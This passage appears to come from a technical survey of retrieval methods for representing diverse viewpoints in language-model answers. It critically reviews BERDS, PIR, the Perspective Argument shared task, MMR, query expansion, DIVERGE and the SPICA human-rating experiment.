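Chen and Choi trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to reproduce GPT-4's judgments of whether each 100-word passage returned by the search contains a given view. To check the model, they labelled 542 pairs of a passage and a view by hand. Two people labelled 176 of these pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 means they agreed no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agreed. Even careful readers therefore often differed on whether a passage contained a view.

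The Mistral judge matched the human labels 87.6% of the time, but only 16.8% of the pairs were positive, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time. The Mistral judge's published scores imply that it missed about 40% of the views people had found and wrongly reported a view in about 7% of the passages without one. On the 176 pairs that two people labelled, they agreed 85.2% of the time, so the judge did about as well as a human. Because the judge makes errors in both directions, comparisons between two retrievers are more reliable than either retriever's absolute score.

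The main score is MRecall. For a question with $m$ known views and a set $D$ of $k$ retrieved passages,

$$\text{MRecall@}k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D \text{ contains at least } \min(m,k) \text{ of the views,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Chen and Choi use five passages and average the result over all questions. They also report precision, the share of passages that contain at least one of the views. Suppose a search on school prayer returns four passages against it and one about the history of a court case. Precision is 80%, but MRecall is 0 because no passage supports school prayer. Another search returns one passage for, one against and three about school lunches. Its precision is only 40%, but its MRecall is 1.

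MRecall also gives the full score to a set with four opponents and one supporter, so it can't detect wrong proportions. The Wasserstein distance is designed to measure those.

### Coverage by corpus

Chen and Choi searched Wikipedia, Sphere (a web snapshot), and the pages Google returned for each question. The best retriever on all three collections was NV-Embed-v2, which led a public ranking of embedding models in October 2024.

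| Corpus | Passages | Precision, top 5 | MRecall, top 5 | MRecall, pooled results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 22 million | 36.2% | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Sphere | 906 million | 67.2% | 39.5% | 89.2% |
| Google results | about 4,500 per question | 61.2% | 35.4% | 81.0% |

At best, five passages covered all the known views on only about 40% of questions. Irrelevant passages explain part of this shortfall, but probably not all of it. Suppose each passage from Sphere has a 67% chance of taking a side, with either side equally likely and each passage independent of the others. Five passages would then miss a given side with probability $(1-0.336)^5\approx0.13$ and would include both sides about 75% of the time. The observed 40% is barely half that. Some questions have hardly any relevant passages, which accounts for some of the gap, but the passages also seem to cluster on one side.

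The last column helps show whether views are missing because of the retriever or the collection. Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from each of the other retrievers and checked whether the pool contained every view. On Wikipedia it often didn't, which is unsurprising for an encyclopedia with a neutrality policy. Sphere seems to contain both sides of most questions. However, 89% is probably too high, because a judge that wrongly finds a view in even a small share of passages has hundreds of chances to do so in a pool this large. It still looks safe to conclude that the web contains more views than the top five passages do.

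On Wikipedia, MRecall rose from 6.2% with DPR (2020) to 14.4% with Contriever (2022), 15.4% with TART (2023) and 17.9% with NV-Embed-v2 (2024). Embedding models released since then may well do better, so the 40% describes the search tools of 2024. The Google figure is also hard to reproduce because search results change. Chen and Choi cite earlier work in which only 30% of the URLs returned for a query reappeared two months later.

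### Leaning towards "yes" and towards the query's wording

When the top five passages covered only one side of a question, it was more often the supporting side. This held for all four retrievers that Chen and Choi examined, including BM25, which matches words without using embeddings.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, found a similar lean in a collection with equal numbers of supporting and opposing claims. On average, the first result supported the query's claim 58.5% of the time, and Contriever had the strongest lean, at 66.1%. In a balanced collection of news articles, right-wing outlets supplied 38% to 44% of the relevant results for five of the six retrievers, where an even split would have given them a third. The sixth, TART, found too few relevant articles for its percentage to mean much.

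Chen and Choi also tested what happens when the query itself takes a side. They replaced each question with a statement of one of its views, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", and measured the lean of the results as

$$\Delta=\frac{p-n}{p},$$

where $p$ and $n$ are the percentages of passages that contain the supporting and the opposing view. If 40% of passages support a proposal and 30% oppose it, $\Delta$ is 0.25. On Wikipedia, a supporting statement raised $\Delta$ for every retriever and an opposing one lowered it. The web collections gave the same pattern, except with DPR.

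Chen and Choi call this *retriever sycophancy*, by analogy with chatbots that agree with their users. Shared wording is a likely cause, since a text in favour of prayer time will often repeat the words of a query in favour of it. That could also explain some of the lean that Zhao and colleagues measured. The queries they treat as neutral are claims, such as that schools should allow military recruitment, so shared wording would favour supporting texts. The lean in BERDS is harder to explain this way because its queries are questions, although "Should schools set aside time for prayer?" still shares more words with the "yes" side.

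Searching each belief group's texts separately would not remove this problem. If a user asks "Why do our schools need time for prayer?", the search of secular families' texts may return only those from the few who want it. The model would then report an unusual position as the group's view. A simple precaution would be to search each group's texts with both a supporting and an opposing version of the question, though BERDS doesn't test this.

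### Naming the wanted side or group

A query can also state the wanted perspective. Zhao and colleagues built the PIR benchmark to test whether retrievers respond to such requests. They reworked six existing datasets into 7,494 queries, each with a topic and a perspective. For some, the retriever must find a claim that supports or opposes an argument, and for others, a news article on terrorism from left-wing or right-wing media.

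The p-Recall@5 measure gives a retriever credit for each perspective whose correct document is among the first five results. If the search finds the supporting claim but not the opposing one, the topic scores 0.5. Each dataset's score is the average over its topics, and the overall score is the average over datasets.

| Retriever | All six datasets | Supporting or opposing claims | Left, right or centre news |
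| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 35.8% | 39.1% | 17.6% |
| DPR | 33.2% | 35.3% | 7.8% |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 41.8% | 50.0% | 13.0% |
| SimCSE, supervised | 44.3% | 52.1% | 10.8% |
| Contriever | 4.9% | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| TART | 7.8% | 9.2% | 1.7% |

The news task comes closest to naming a belief group, and every retriever found the right article in fewer than one case in five. An article's text seldom identifies its outlet as left-wing, so a query containing that phrase has little to match. Supervised SimCSE, whose training included sentence pairs that contradict each other, did best with supporting and opposing claims, but it beat the unsupervised version by only two points. Contriever's very poor results here don't fit its good results in BERDS, perhaps because Chen and Choi used a version with extra training on search queries.

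Even the better scores may exaggerate how much naming a perspective changes the results. A retriever that ignores the word "opposes" and returns the same five claims for both queries would still score 100% if the five included both the supporting and the opposing claim. A stricter test would require the claim with the requested stance to rank above the other.

Naming a group in a query can also have very uneven effects. In another PIR task, Zhao and colleagues asked for news from particular countries, with the same number of articles for each. With supervised SimCSE, users had about an 80% chance of finding the right article when they asked for Colombia or Brazil, and about 20% for France or Guatemala. A system that relies on group names in its queries might likewise represent some belief groups much better than others.

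Zhao and colleagues propose a change to the embeddings. They compute an embedding $\mathbf q$ for the full query and another, $\mathbf p$, for the phrase that names the perspective. They then replace $\mathbf q$ with

$$\mathbf q_p=\mathbf q-\frac{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf p}{\lVert\mathbf p\rVert^2}\,\mathbf p,$$

and can apply the same step to every stored document. This raised the average score of supervised SimCSE from 44.3% to 46.4%, or 46.0% when they changed only the query. They describe the step as emphasizing the perspective, but the formula removes the part of the query that points in the direction of the perspective phrase. Simply adding the embeddings of the topic and the phrase gave 45.8%, almost as good a result from the opposite operation. The gain is therefore weak evidence for their explanation.

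They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo write essays for or against 30 claims, using five retrieved texts. The correlation between the requested stance and the essay's sentiment was 0.16 without retrieval and −0.02 with ordinary retrieval. It rose to 0.21 when they adjusted the embeddings of both query and documents, and to 0.39 when they supplied the correct texts. The exact values are uncertain with only 30 claims, and sentiment is a crude measure of stance. Still, the test illustrates the danger of retrieving texts that are relevant but argue against the requested stance.

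### Swiss candidates and socio-cultural labels

The Perspective Argument Retrieval shared task, a 2024 competition, tested group labels more directly. Its organizers added socio-cultural labels to statements by Swiss election candidates. The statements come from Smartvote, a website where candidates answer political questions and can add a short comment.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2020) had already collected 67,000 such comments in *X-stance*. Candidates choose "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no" before they comment, so each comment is labeled with the candidate's own stance and the benchmark doesn't need a judge like the one in BERDS. But Vamvas and Sennrich left out all personal attributes, so their dataset can't show whether a search finds the views of a particular group.

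The shared task had three scenarios. In the first, the system only had to find arguments relevant to a question. In the second, the query named a socio-cultural property and the system could use the stored labels. In the third, the system had to infer the property from the text.

The winning system, which Zhang and Braun (2024) describe in *Twente-BMS-NLP at PerspectiveArg 2024*, combined a *bi-encoder* with a *cross-encoder*. The bi-encoder computes separate embeddings for the question and each argument, which makes it fast enough to search all the arguments. The cross-encoder then processes the question and one argument together and scores the pair. For the third scenario, Zhang and Braun tried to predict the argument writers' labels from linguistic features. They found this difficult, which they attribute to the length and genre of the texts. Smartvote limits comments to 500 characters.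 One candidate in the *X-stance* data writes only a single sentence saying that free-trade agreements threaten the quality of Swiss products, which reveals a position on trade but very little about the writer's age or religion.

The third-placed entry, *GESIS-DSM at PerpectiveArg2024* (2024), added features of writing style and did particularly well compared with other entries in the hardest scenario, where it had to infer the author's background. Style may therefore carry some information about a person's group. But a good result relative to other systems doesn't show that such guesses are accurate enough to put in a prompt as a group's opinion.

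In retrieval-augmented prompting, it is safer to collect a group label with each text and search only the texts with the relevant label. A filter on the label "secular families" returns only letters from those families, whereas a query that mentions secular families may return letters about them from anyone.

### Re-ranking and generated queries

Where the labels don't separate the positions, a designer can try to make the retrieved texts differ more from each other. *Maximal marginal relevance* (MMR), a method from 1998, does this after an ordinary search. From the candidates $R$, it repeatedly adds to the selected set $S$ the document

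$$\arg\max_{d\in R\setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}_1(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d'\in S}\mathrm{Sim}_2(d,d')\Big].$$

The first term increases with a document's similarity to the question $q$. The second subtracts a penalty for resembling a document already in the set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Stance may contribute little to a text's score, as the school-prayer texts show. In the simplified embeddings given earlier, text 1 (for prayer time) and text 4 (against) each have a similarity of 0.99 to the question and 0.98 to each other. Suppose the method has selected text 1 and must choose between text 4 and another supporter's letter with the same embedding as text 1. With $\lambda=0.75$, text 4 scores $0.75\times0.99-0.25\times0.98=0.498$, and the supporter's letter scores $0.75\times0.99-0.25\times1=0.493$. The method selects text 4, but it would have selected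 the other letter if that letter's similarity to the question had been 1.00.

Agrawal and colleagues' point that opposing texts can have similar embeddings is thus a serious objection to MMR. Chen and Choi tested MMR by re-ranking the top 100 passages for each question, with $\lambda$ tuned on separate questions.

In *query expansion*, GPT-4 writes several possible views on the question before the search, without seeing the ones in the benchmark. The retriever then searches with each view. The system takes the best passage from each search in turn, then the second best from each, skipping duplicates, until it has five passages.

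The table gives MRecall for both remedies.

| Corpus and retriever | Ordinary search | With MMR | With query expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.4% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.7% | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.6% | 33.6% | 33.7% |
| Google results, BM25 | 21.6% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.4% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

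Across eight settings, two of them with DPR, MMR improved coverage in four, by at most 2.9 percentage points, and lowered precision in all eight. These results support much of the objection. Chen and Choi make the complementary point that two texts can look different and still take the same view, for example by giving unrelated reasons for it.

Embeddings must contain some information about stance, because changing a query from one side to the other shifted the results in the sycophancy test. Query expansion uses that shift. For example, a query that argues against prayer time retrieves texts against it, and a second query retrieves texts in favour. Query expansion improved coverage in six of eight settings, with the largest relative gain, 27%, for BM25 on Wikipedia.

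That result may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same version of GPT-4 wrote most of the benchmark's views, wrote the views used as queries, and supplied the labels that trained the judge. Its queries might match human-written views less well. Query expansion is also limited to views the model generates, which may not include the view of a father who supports prayer but opposes prayer time.

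Better judgments of relevance can also improve coverage. TART, used here as a cross-encoder, re-scored Contriever's top 100 passages and raised MRecall on Sphere from 30.6% to 36.0%, a larger gain than either MMR or query expansion achieved there. TART has no rule that favours variety, but putting more relevant passages in the top five makes it more likely that both sides appear. Chen and Choi didn't apply MMR or query expansion to TART or NV-Embed-v2 because of the computation required, so it is unclear how much these methods would add to a stronger retriever.

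### Searching for one viewpoint at a time

*DIVERGE* (2026) combines generated viewpoints with a form of MMR over several rounds. It first answers the question from an ordinary web search and summarizes the viewpoint of that answer. In each later round, the model proposes a viewpoint that the earlier ones leave out, turns it into a search query, retrieves new pages and re-ranks them. The ranking rewards relevance to the new query and penalizes similarity to passages from earlier rounds and to those already chosen in the current one. The model then writes an answer from the new viewpoint and the retrieved evidence, and revises it so that it still addresses the original question.

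For school prayer, the first answer might be about religious freedom and the second about a child who stays seated during the prayer. A third round could then search for religious parents who object to teachers leading prayer. Query expansion, as Chen and Choi tested it, generates all the viewpoints in advance, so it can't use earlier answers to identify a missing one.

The tests used 100 questions from each of two datasets, with ten answers per question. One dataset, IssueBench, consists of political and social questions. The main score combines diversity with answer quality, as judged by a language model. One measure of diversity is the share of claims in the ten answers that don't closely resemble another claim. With GPT-5-mini on IssueBench, the combined score was 0.35 without retrieval and 0.22 with ordinary retrieval. Adding MMR to ordinary retrieval gave 0.28, and adding several rewritten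 queries gave 0.32. *DIVERGE* scored 0.72. Across models and datasets, it roughly doubled diversity compared with asking the model directly, while quality fell by less than 2%.

These figures aren't comparable with MRecall because they measure the finished answers. Ten answers can also be diverse without including the opposing view if they give different reasons for the same position. In a test with GPT-5-mini, removing the web search lowered the quality of the answers, so the evidence it found was useful. But the published scores don't show how many sides the retrieved pages contained, and according to the paper, the method may still underrepresent minority perspectives.

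## An experiment with human raters on choosing examples by group norms

A search may find every side of a question and still produce an answer that its intended readers dislike. Chen and colleagues' SPICA, a system built around a scenario bank and published in final form in 2025, is the main attempt to measure this with human raters. It tests retrieval-augmented prompting directly, but only for steerable pluralism. The model writes an answer for one belief group, members of that group rate it, and no later step merges the answers of several groups.

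The raters judged whether a reply was appropriate for a chatbot to give, not whether it reported their group's views. So an evangelical parent could give the highest rating to a polite refusal that contains none of her opinions.

### The same values in a different order

Chen and colleagues start by observing that two groups can hold the same values but rank them differently. Both groups may want a chatbot to be helpful and safe, but one puts helpfulness first when those goals conflict.

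In their illustration, a user asks "Should I believe in God?" The most similar stored question is about the pros and cons of religion, and its reply lists some of each. A less similar question is whether to lie to a friend to spare their feelings, and its reply politely declines to make personal decisions for the user. The first example suits a group that wants to see the arguments, while the second suits a group that doesn't want chatbots to advise on personal matters. Cosine similarity selects the first example for both groups.

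Ordinary in-context alignment can already show each group's favourite reply to the question it retrieves. SPICA also uses the group's ratings to help choose which question to retrieve.

### Stability and contrast

For a scenario with prompt $x$, let $Y$ be the set of responses and let $r_p(x,y)$ be person $p$'s rating of response $y$. Each response belongs to a fixed class, and Chen and colleagues used five: a refusal, brief facts, detailed facts, a survey of perspectives, and a firm opinion. Every scenario contains all five, which makes a low rating easier to interpret. For example, a refusal rated 2 may still be a group's favourite if every other response got a 1.

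Individual ratings let a designer regroup the raters later and measure how far they agree. Chen and colleagues derive two measures from Jay Jackson's 1960 account of social norms. *Stability* is high when the members of a group give the same response similar ratings:

$$g_{\text{stability}}(x')=-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(r_p(x',y)-\bar r(x',y)\big)^2 .$$

Here $x'$ is a stored scenario, $P$ is the set of raters from the group, and $\bar r(x',y)$ is their average rating of response $y$. The maximum is 0, which means complete agreement.

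*Contrast* is high when each rater separates good responses sharply from bad ones:

$$g_{\text{contrast}}(x')=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\big(r_p(x',y)-\bar r_p(x')\big)^2 .$$

In this formula $\bar r_p(x')$ is one rater's average over all the responses. The formula follows the paper's text, which describes contrast as the variance between responses for each rater. The paper prints the same symbol for the mean in its formulas for stability and contrast, which, taken literally, would make contrast equal to stability with the sign reversed.

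### A worked example

Suppose an evangelical parent asks whether public schools should set aside time for prayer. The bank holds two invented scenarios. For each, two evangelical parents have rated three classes of response.

| Stored question | Rater | Refusal | Facts | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should a football coach lead the team in prayer? | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
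| Should I let my daughter stop going to church? | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In the coach scenario, the two ratings of each response differ by two points, so each is one point from their average. The variance is 1 for every response and stability is −1. Rater 1's ratings have an average of 2 and a variance of $(1+0+1)/3=0.67$. Rater 2's have an average of 4 and the same variance, so contrast is 0.67.

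In the church scenario, the variances between raters are 0, 0.25 and 1, which gives a stability of −0.42. The variance across responses is $(4+0+4)/3=2.67$ for rater 1 and 0.67 for rater 2, which gives a contrast of 1.67. This scenario is better on both measures.

SPICA combines the measures with cosine similarity in a weighted sum, which works as a distance, so the scenario with the lowest value comes first:

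$$\bar d(x,x')=w_d\cos(x,x')+w_s\,g_{\text{stability}}(x')+w_c\,g_{\text{contrast}}(x')+c .$$

Suppose the weights are $w_d=-0.2$, $w_s=-0.3$ and $w_c=-0.1$, with $c=2$. The coach scenario has a similarity of 0.7 to the new question and the church scenario has 0.5. Then

$$\bar d_{\text{coach}}=2-0.14+0.30-0.07=2.09,\qquad \bar d_{\text{church}}=2-0.10+0.125-0.17\approx1.86 .$$

Similarity alone would select the coach scenario, in which the parents' favourite response is a recommendation. The weighted score selects the church scenario instead, so the model is given an example in which the parents' favourite is a refusal.

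That change isn't necessarily an improvement, because these parents don't want a chatbot to decide a family matter but might welcome a recommendation on school policy. The stability formula counts the two raters of the coach scenario as disagreeing, even though they rank the responses in the same order and one just gives higher marks. It also lowers the score of any scenario that divides a group, so the father's objection to teacher-led prayer would make his group's examples on that subject less likely to appear.

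The two measures show how much a group's members agree about the responses to a question and how firmly they hold their views. Neither directly shows which value the group puts first, so the order of its values can be seen only through the responses its members prefer.

### How regression sets the weights

Chen and colleagues fit a separate set of weights for each group. They take questions for which the group has already rated the responses and compare those ratings with the ratings in each stored scenario. For person $p$, who rated the responses to question $x$, and person $q$, who rated those in scenario $x'$, the mismatch is

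$$L=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\big(r_p(x,y)-r_q(x',y)\big)^2}.$$

(The formula in the paper leaves out the division by $|Y|$, although the paper calls the result a root mean squared error. With a fixed number of response classes, this doesn't affect which scenario has the lower mismatch.)

Suppose a parent rates the three kinds of response to the school-prayer question 4, 3 and 2. Her mismatch is $\sqrt{(1+0+1)/3}=0.82$ with the first rater of the church scenario and $\sqrt{(9+1+1)/3}=1.91$ with the first rater of the coach scenario. The designer averages over all such pairs of raters to get one mismatch for each combination of question and scenario. Linear regression then finds the weights that make $\bar d$ the best predictor of those mismatches. For a question nobody has rated, the system computes $\bar d$ for every stored scenario and retrieves those with the lowest predicted mismatch.

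The weight on similarity tended to be the smallest of the three in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues expected this because similarity scores cover a different range from the other two measures. But that range is narrower, so similarity would need a larger weight than the others to have the same influence. Related and unrelated questions may differ in cosine similarity by a few tenths, while a variance on a scale from 1 to 5 can reach 4. With a smaller weight, similarity has very little influence.

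This matters because stability and contrast don't depend on the new question. If they dominate the score, a group will get much the same examples whatever the user asks. The paper doesn't report how often SPICA retrieved the same scenarios. For the non-religious groups, the weight on similarity was sometimes positive, so the system favoured scenarios that were less similar to the question. Chen and colleagues suggest that non-religious people may see less connection between religious topics.

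### Four ways to show an example

A scenario holds more than one response, so it can enter the prompt in several forms. The system can show only the response with the highest average rating (*positive*), or add the one with the lowest (*contrasting*). It can give the text of a response or an instruction that describes the class of response. Together these choices make four prompt designs. For the church scenario they would contain the following:

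| Design | Content of the example |
| --- | --- |
| Positive instruction | Appropriate strategy: politely refuse to give further help |
| Contrasting instructions | The same, plus "Somewhat inappropriate strategy: give a recommendation" |
| Positive response | The full text of the refusal, with the label "Appropriate" |
| Contrasting responses | The full texts of the refusal and the recommendation, each with its label |

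The labels come from the wording of the rating scale. The refusal averaged 5, or "appropriate", and the recommendation averaged 2, or "somewhat inappropriate". Contrasting responses contain the most information but take up the most space. A positive instruction is short and easy to follow, but it leaves out how the group likes a refusal to sound.

### Questions, annotators and models

The questions came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. PRISM's participants started some conversations on any subject, some about values and some about controversial matters. Chen and colleagues dropped the conversations on any subject, which were mostly requests for information, and sampled randomly from the rest. They put 360 questions in the scenario bank, used 150 to fit the weights and compare prompt designs, and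 kept 75 for the final test. These questions are more contentious than the ones people ordinarily ask a chatbot, so group differences are more likely to appear.

The models under test wrote three new responses in each of the five classes to replace PRISM's own replies. PRISM's replies came from models that developers had already trained towards a general set of values, so the replies might not include any that a particular group would want.

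The four belief groups were Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats and who did or didn't take part regularly in religious activities. Chen and colleagues chose these labels partly because they could recruit enough people for each, and they warn that their participants don't represent the wider groups.

For the scenario bank and the weights, 544 annotators rated 15 questions each, with one response from each class. They scored both the text and the general strategy behind it from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). The study guaranteed two annotators per group for each scenario. There can't have been more, because the $544\times15=8{,}160$ sets of ratings are exactly the number required for 510 scenarios, two models, four groups and two annotators per group.

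The two models were GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Cosine similarity used embeddings from OpenAI in every condition. The default answer came from the same model with no examples and a general instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe.

New raters then judged the answers. In the first round, 240 people compared the four prompt designs on the development questions. In the final round, 120 people rated answers to the 75 held-out questions. The interface attributed the answers to different chatbots with code names. Chen and colleagues report each result as the rating of an answer minus the same person's rating of the default answer. A result of +0.10 means an answer scored a tenth of a point above the default on the 5-point scale.

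### Results by group

Two designs did best for GPT-4o in the first round. Contrasting responses scored 0.10 above the default answer, with a significant difference between designs ($p=0.030$), and a positive instruction scored 0.07 above it. The final round compared both designs, using SPICA's retrieval, with an ordinary system that ranked scenarios by similarity and showed only the best response from each. The next table gives the GPT-4o results and the average mismatch of the retrieved scenarios on the development questions.

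| Group | Mismatch, similarity only | Mismatch, SPICA | Rating, similarity only | Rating, SPICA with instruction | Rating, SPICA with contrasting responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, religious | 1.52 | 1.26 | +0.11 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Democrats, not religious | 1.64 | 1.48 | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Republicans, religious | 1.71 | 1.50 | −0.07 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Republicans, not religious | 1.53 | 1.44 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
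| All four | 1.60 | 1.42 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

With similarity-only retrieval, both Republican groups preferred the default answer on average, even though the examples showed responses that their own group had rated highest. With SPICA and contrasting responses, all four groups preferred the answer written for them. Both Republican groups rated SPICA's answers 0.16 points higher than those from similarity-only retrieval ($p=0.044$ for the non-religious group and $p=0.051$ for the religious group), while both Democratic groups rated them slightly lower. Across all groups, SPICA's answers scored 0.05 points higher, not a significant difference.

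Chen and colleagues conclude that SPICA mainly helps groups that existing models serve poorly, and cite earlier work that found a liberal lean in many models. The pattern fits that explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it. The paper reports only differences from the default answer, so we can't tell from it whether Republicans rated the default answer lower than Democrats did.

Llama 3 8B showed almost no benefit. Compared with the default answer, similarity-only retrieval scored 0.05 lower, SPICA with an instruction scored 0.11 lower, and SPICA with contrasting responses scored 0.005 higher. None of the differences were significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may be worse at generalising from examples.

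### Better matches without better ratings

SPICA lowered the mismatch for every group, but part of this fall follows from how the score works. For a single response, the average squared difference over all pairs of raters is

$$(\mu-\mu')^2+\sigma^2+\sigma'^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the group's average ratings for the new question and the stored scenario, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are the variances between its raters. A search that prefers stable scenarios makes $\sigma'^2$ smaller. The mismatch then falls even if the average ratings are no closer than before. Chen and colleagues also measured it on the same 150 questions that they had used to fit the weights, which favours SPICA, and they remark that the improvement should not be surprising.

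The human ratings of the finished answers avoid both problems, and changes in these ratings don't track changes in mismatch. Religious Democrats had the largest fall in mismatch, but rated the answers with contrasting responses no higher than before. Non-religious Republicans had the smallest fall and one of the two largest gains in rating. On Llama 3 8B, the mismatch for religious Republicans fell from 1.56 to 1.12, the biggest improvement in the experiment, but their ratings were only 0.05 above the default. Lower mismatch is therefore poor evidence that a group will like the answer more.

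### Two changes at once

The +0.16 gain came from comparing two systems that differed in both retrieval metric and prompt design, so either difference could have caused it. The ordinary system showed one good response per scenario, while SPICA showed a good one and a bad one.

The first round indicates how much the prompt design contributes, because all four designs used SPICA's retrieval. The by-group figures that Chen and colleagues printed in the 2024 version of the paper are these:

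| Group | Positive response | Contrasting responses | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, religious | −0.10 | +0.03 | 0.13 |
| Democrats, not religious | −0.07 | +0.02 | 0.09 |
| Republicans, religious | +0.04 | +0.19 | 0.15 |
| Republicans, not religious | −0.04 | +0.16 | 0.20 |

Adding the bad response, with no change in retrieval, raised the ratings of the two Republican groups by 0.15 and 0.20 points, about as much as their whole gain in the final round. The raters and questions were different, so the figures can't simply be subtracted from each other, but they suggest that the metric contributed little to the final gain.

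The results for the instruction version of SPICA support the same conclusion. This version also chose scenarios by group norms, and its average rating was the same as that of similarity-only retrieval. Both Republican groups still preferred the default answer, though the non-religious group preferred it only very slightly.

Chen and colleagues did not test similarity-only retrieval with contrasting responses, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. Until someone runs that test, the better-supported advice is to show the model a response that the group rejects next to one that it likes. A designer can do that with any retrieval metric, as long as the store contains ratings of several responses to the same question.

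### How few people the result rests on

Chen and colleagues set aside a third of the 120 final raters for another test. That leaves 80 people for four groups and two models, or about ten for each combination of group and model. Each of the two Republican groups probably had nine raters for GPT-4o, because their printed averages are all multiples of 1/135, as they would be if nine people had each rated 15 questions.

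By that count, a gain of 0.16 amounts to 22 rating points across 135 answers, which would result if a group rated 22 answers one point higher and the other 113 the same. The smallest advantage over the default answer, +0.05 among non-religious Democrats, amounts to 7 points across 150 answers. All four groups rated SPICA's answers higher on average than the default, but the paper reports no test of whether any group's advantage differs from zero.

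The paper doesn't specify whether the $t$-test behind $p=0.044$ treated each rating as a separate observation. If it did, the true $p$-value could be higher, since 15 ratings from the same person aren't independent.

The study also made eight comparisons between SPICA with contrasting responses and the ordinary system, one for each of four groups on each of two models. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time ($1-0.95^8\approx0.34$). A simple correction for eight tests would require $p<0.006$, and correcting only for the four groups on GPT-4o would still require $p<0.0125$. Neither Republican result is close to either threshold. The two results moved in the same direction by the same amount, which is mildly encouraging, although the shared change in prompt design could account for it.

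The scenario bank also has a small sample. When only two people rate a scenario for a group, one unusual rater can change which response counts as the group's favourite. If individual ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1, the average of two has a standard error of 0.7. Estimates of stability are even less reliable, because two raters may agree by chance, and a search through 360 scenarios for the most stable ones will pick up many such pairs. The annotators may also have read different texts, since the models wrote three responses per class and each annotator saw only one. More raters per scenario might therefore make SPICA work better than it did here.

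### Raters from all four groups in one pool

Chen and colleagues also merged the four groups into one and chose examples using everyone's combined ratings. The raters they had set aside judged the results.

| Model | Similarity only | SPICA with instruction | SPICA with contrasting responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.16 |

Choosing scenarios by group norms brought no significant benefit, and with the same style of example it did slightly worse than choosing by similarity alone. Chen and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a pool of people with different norms has few shared norms for the metric to detect. Prompt design mattered far more on the development questions. Compared with the default, GPT-4o's score changed by 0.19 and 0.20 with the two kinds of instruction, and by −0.03 and 0.00 with the two kinds of response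 text.

The pooled results weaken two claims about the separate groups. The first is that a model as small as Llama 3 8B can't learn from examples, which is hard to reconcile with its score of +0.20, the highest overall in the final round. The second is that people prefer answers written for their own group to answers written for everybody. GPT-4o's best pooled score (+0.11) is higher than its best score with group-specific answers (+0.07), though the difference is small and different people gave the ratings. The experiment offers no evidence of this preference, because nobody rated the two kinds of answer side by side.

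### Work since SPICA

GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B were released in the first half of 2024. A newer model might follow a contrasting pair of examples more reliably, or write a default answer that leaves less room for improvement. No replication of SPICA on a model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared by October 2026.

Later research on in-context examples has mostly addressed other problems. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model to individual users' preferences. *PICACO* (2026) deals with prompts that require conflicting values at once, such as stimulation and tradition.

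The most closely related work is *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026). It also puts examples of a group's preferences in the prompt, but it examines the labels on the examples (such as a group's answer to a survey question) instead of a retrieval metric. The method needs no human ratings. It starts with random labels and keeps changing them until they are *coherent*, meaning that a language model can predict each label well from all the others.

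The researchers compared coherent sets with sets that had the same share of correct labels but randomly scattered errors. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in predicting groups' survey answers was about eight percentage points higher with the coherent sets on both survey datasets. The coherent sets also worked about as well as using the groups' real majority answers as examples (71.7% versus 71.2% accuracy on one dataset and 81.9% versus 81.0% on the other).

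If this carries over to scenario banks, SPICA's metric has a gap, because it scores each scenario separately. One stable, high-contrast scenario might show that evangelical parents want a refusal, and another that they want a firm recommendation. Each example is clear, but the model must still infer the rule that these parents want refusals on family matters and firm recommendations on school policy. A metric that scores the whole set could favour examples that make such a rule easier to infer.

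The comparison is limited, though, because the coherent labels are the ones a language model can readily predict, so their errors tend to match what such models would already predict about the group. Random errors contradict those predictions and may therefore do more damage. Democrats and Republicans gained significantly from the coherent examples while Independents did not, which would make sense if the method works best for groups whose views the model already predicts well.

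Mahbub and colleagues also tested smaller models, with mixed results. OLMo-3-7B did worse with coherent examples than with none on three of four datasets. One task, about which of two replies a type of user prefers, is close to what SPICA's raters judged. On that task, the smaller model in each of three families gained more than the larger one.

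## Survey experiments on what a group label tells the model

Mahbub and colleagues improved a model's predictions about groups by using examples that no member of those groups had labelled. The model must therefore already contain some information about groups such as Republicans or Jordanians, and the prompt can affect how much of it the model uses. Opinion surveys are convenient for measuring this because they record both who people are and what they answered. An experimenter can put part of this record in the prompt and check the model's predictions against the rest.

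A prompt can carry four kinds of information about a group or its members. For an invented evangelical mother, they might look like this:

| Kind of information | Content of the prompt |
| --- | --- |
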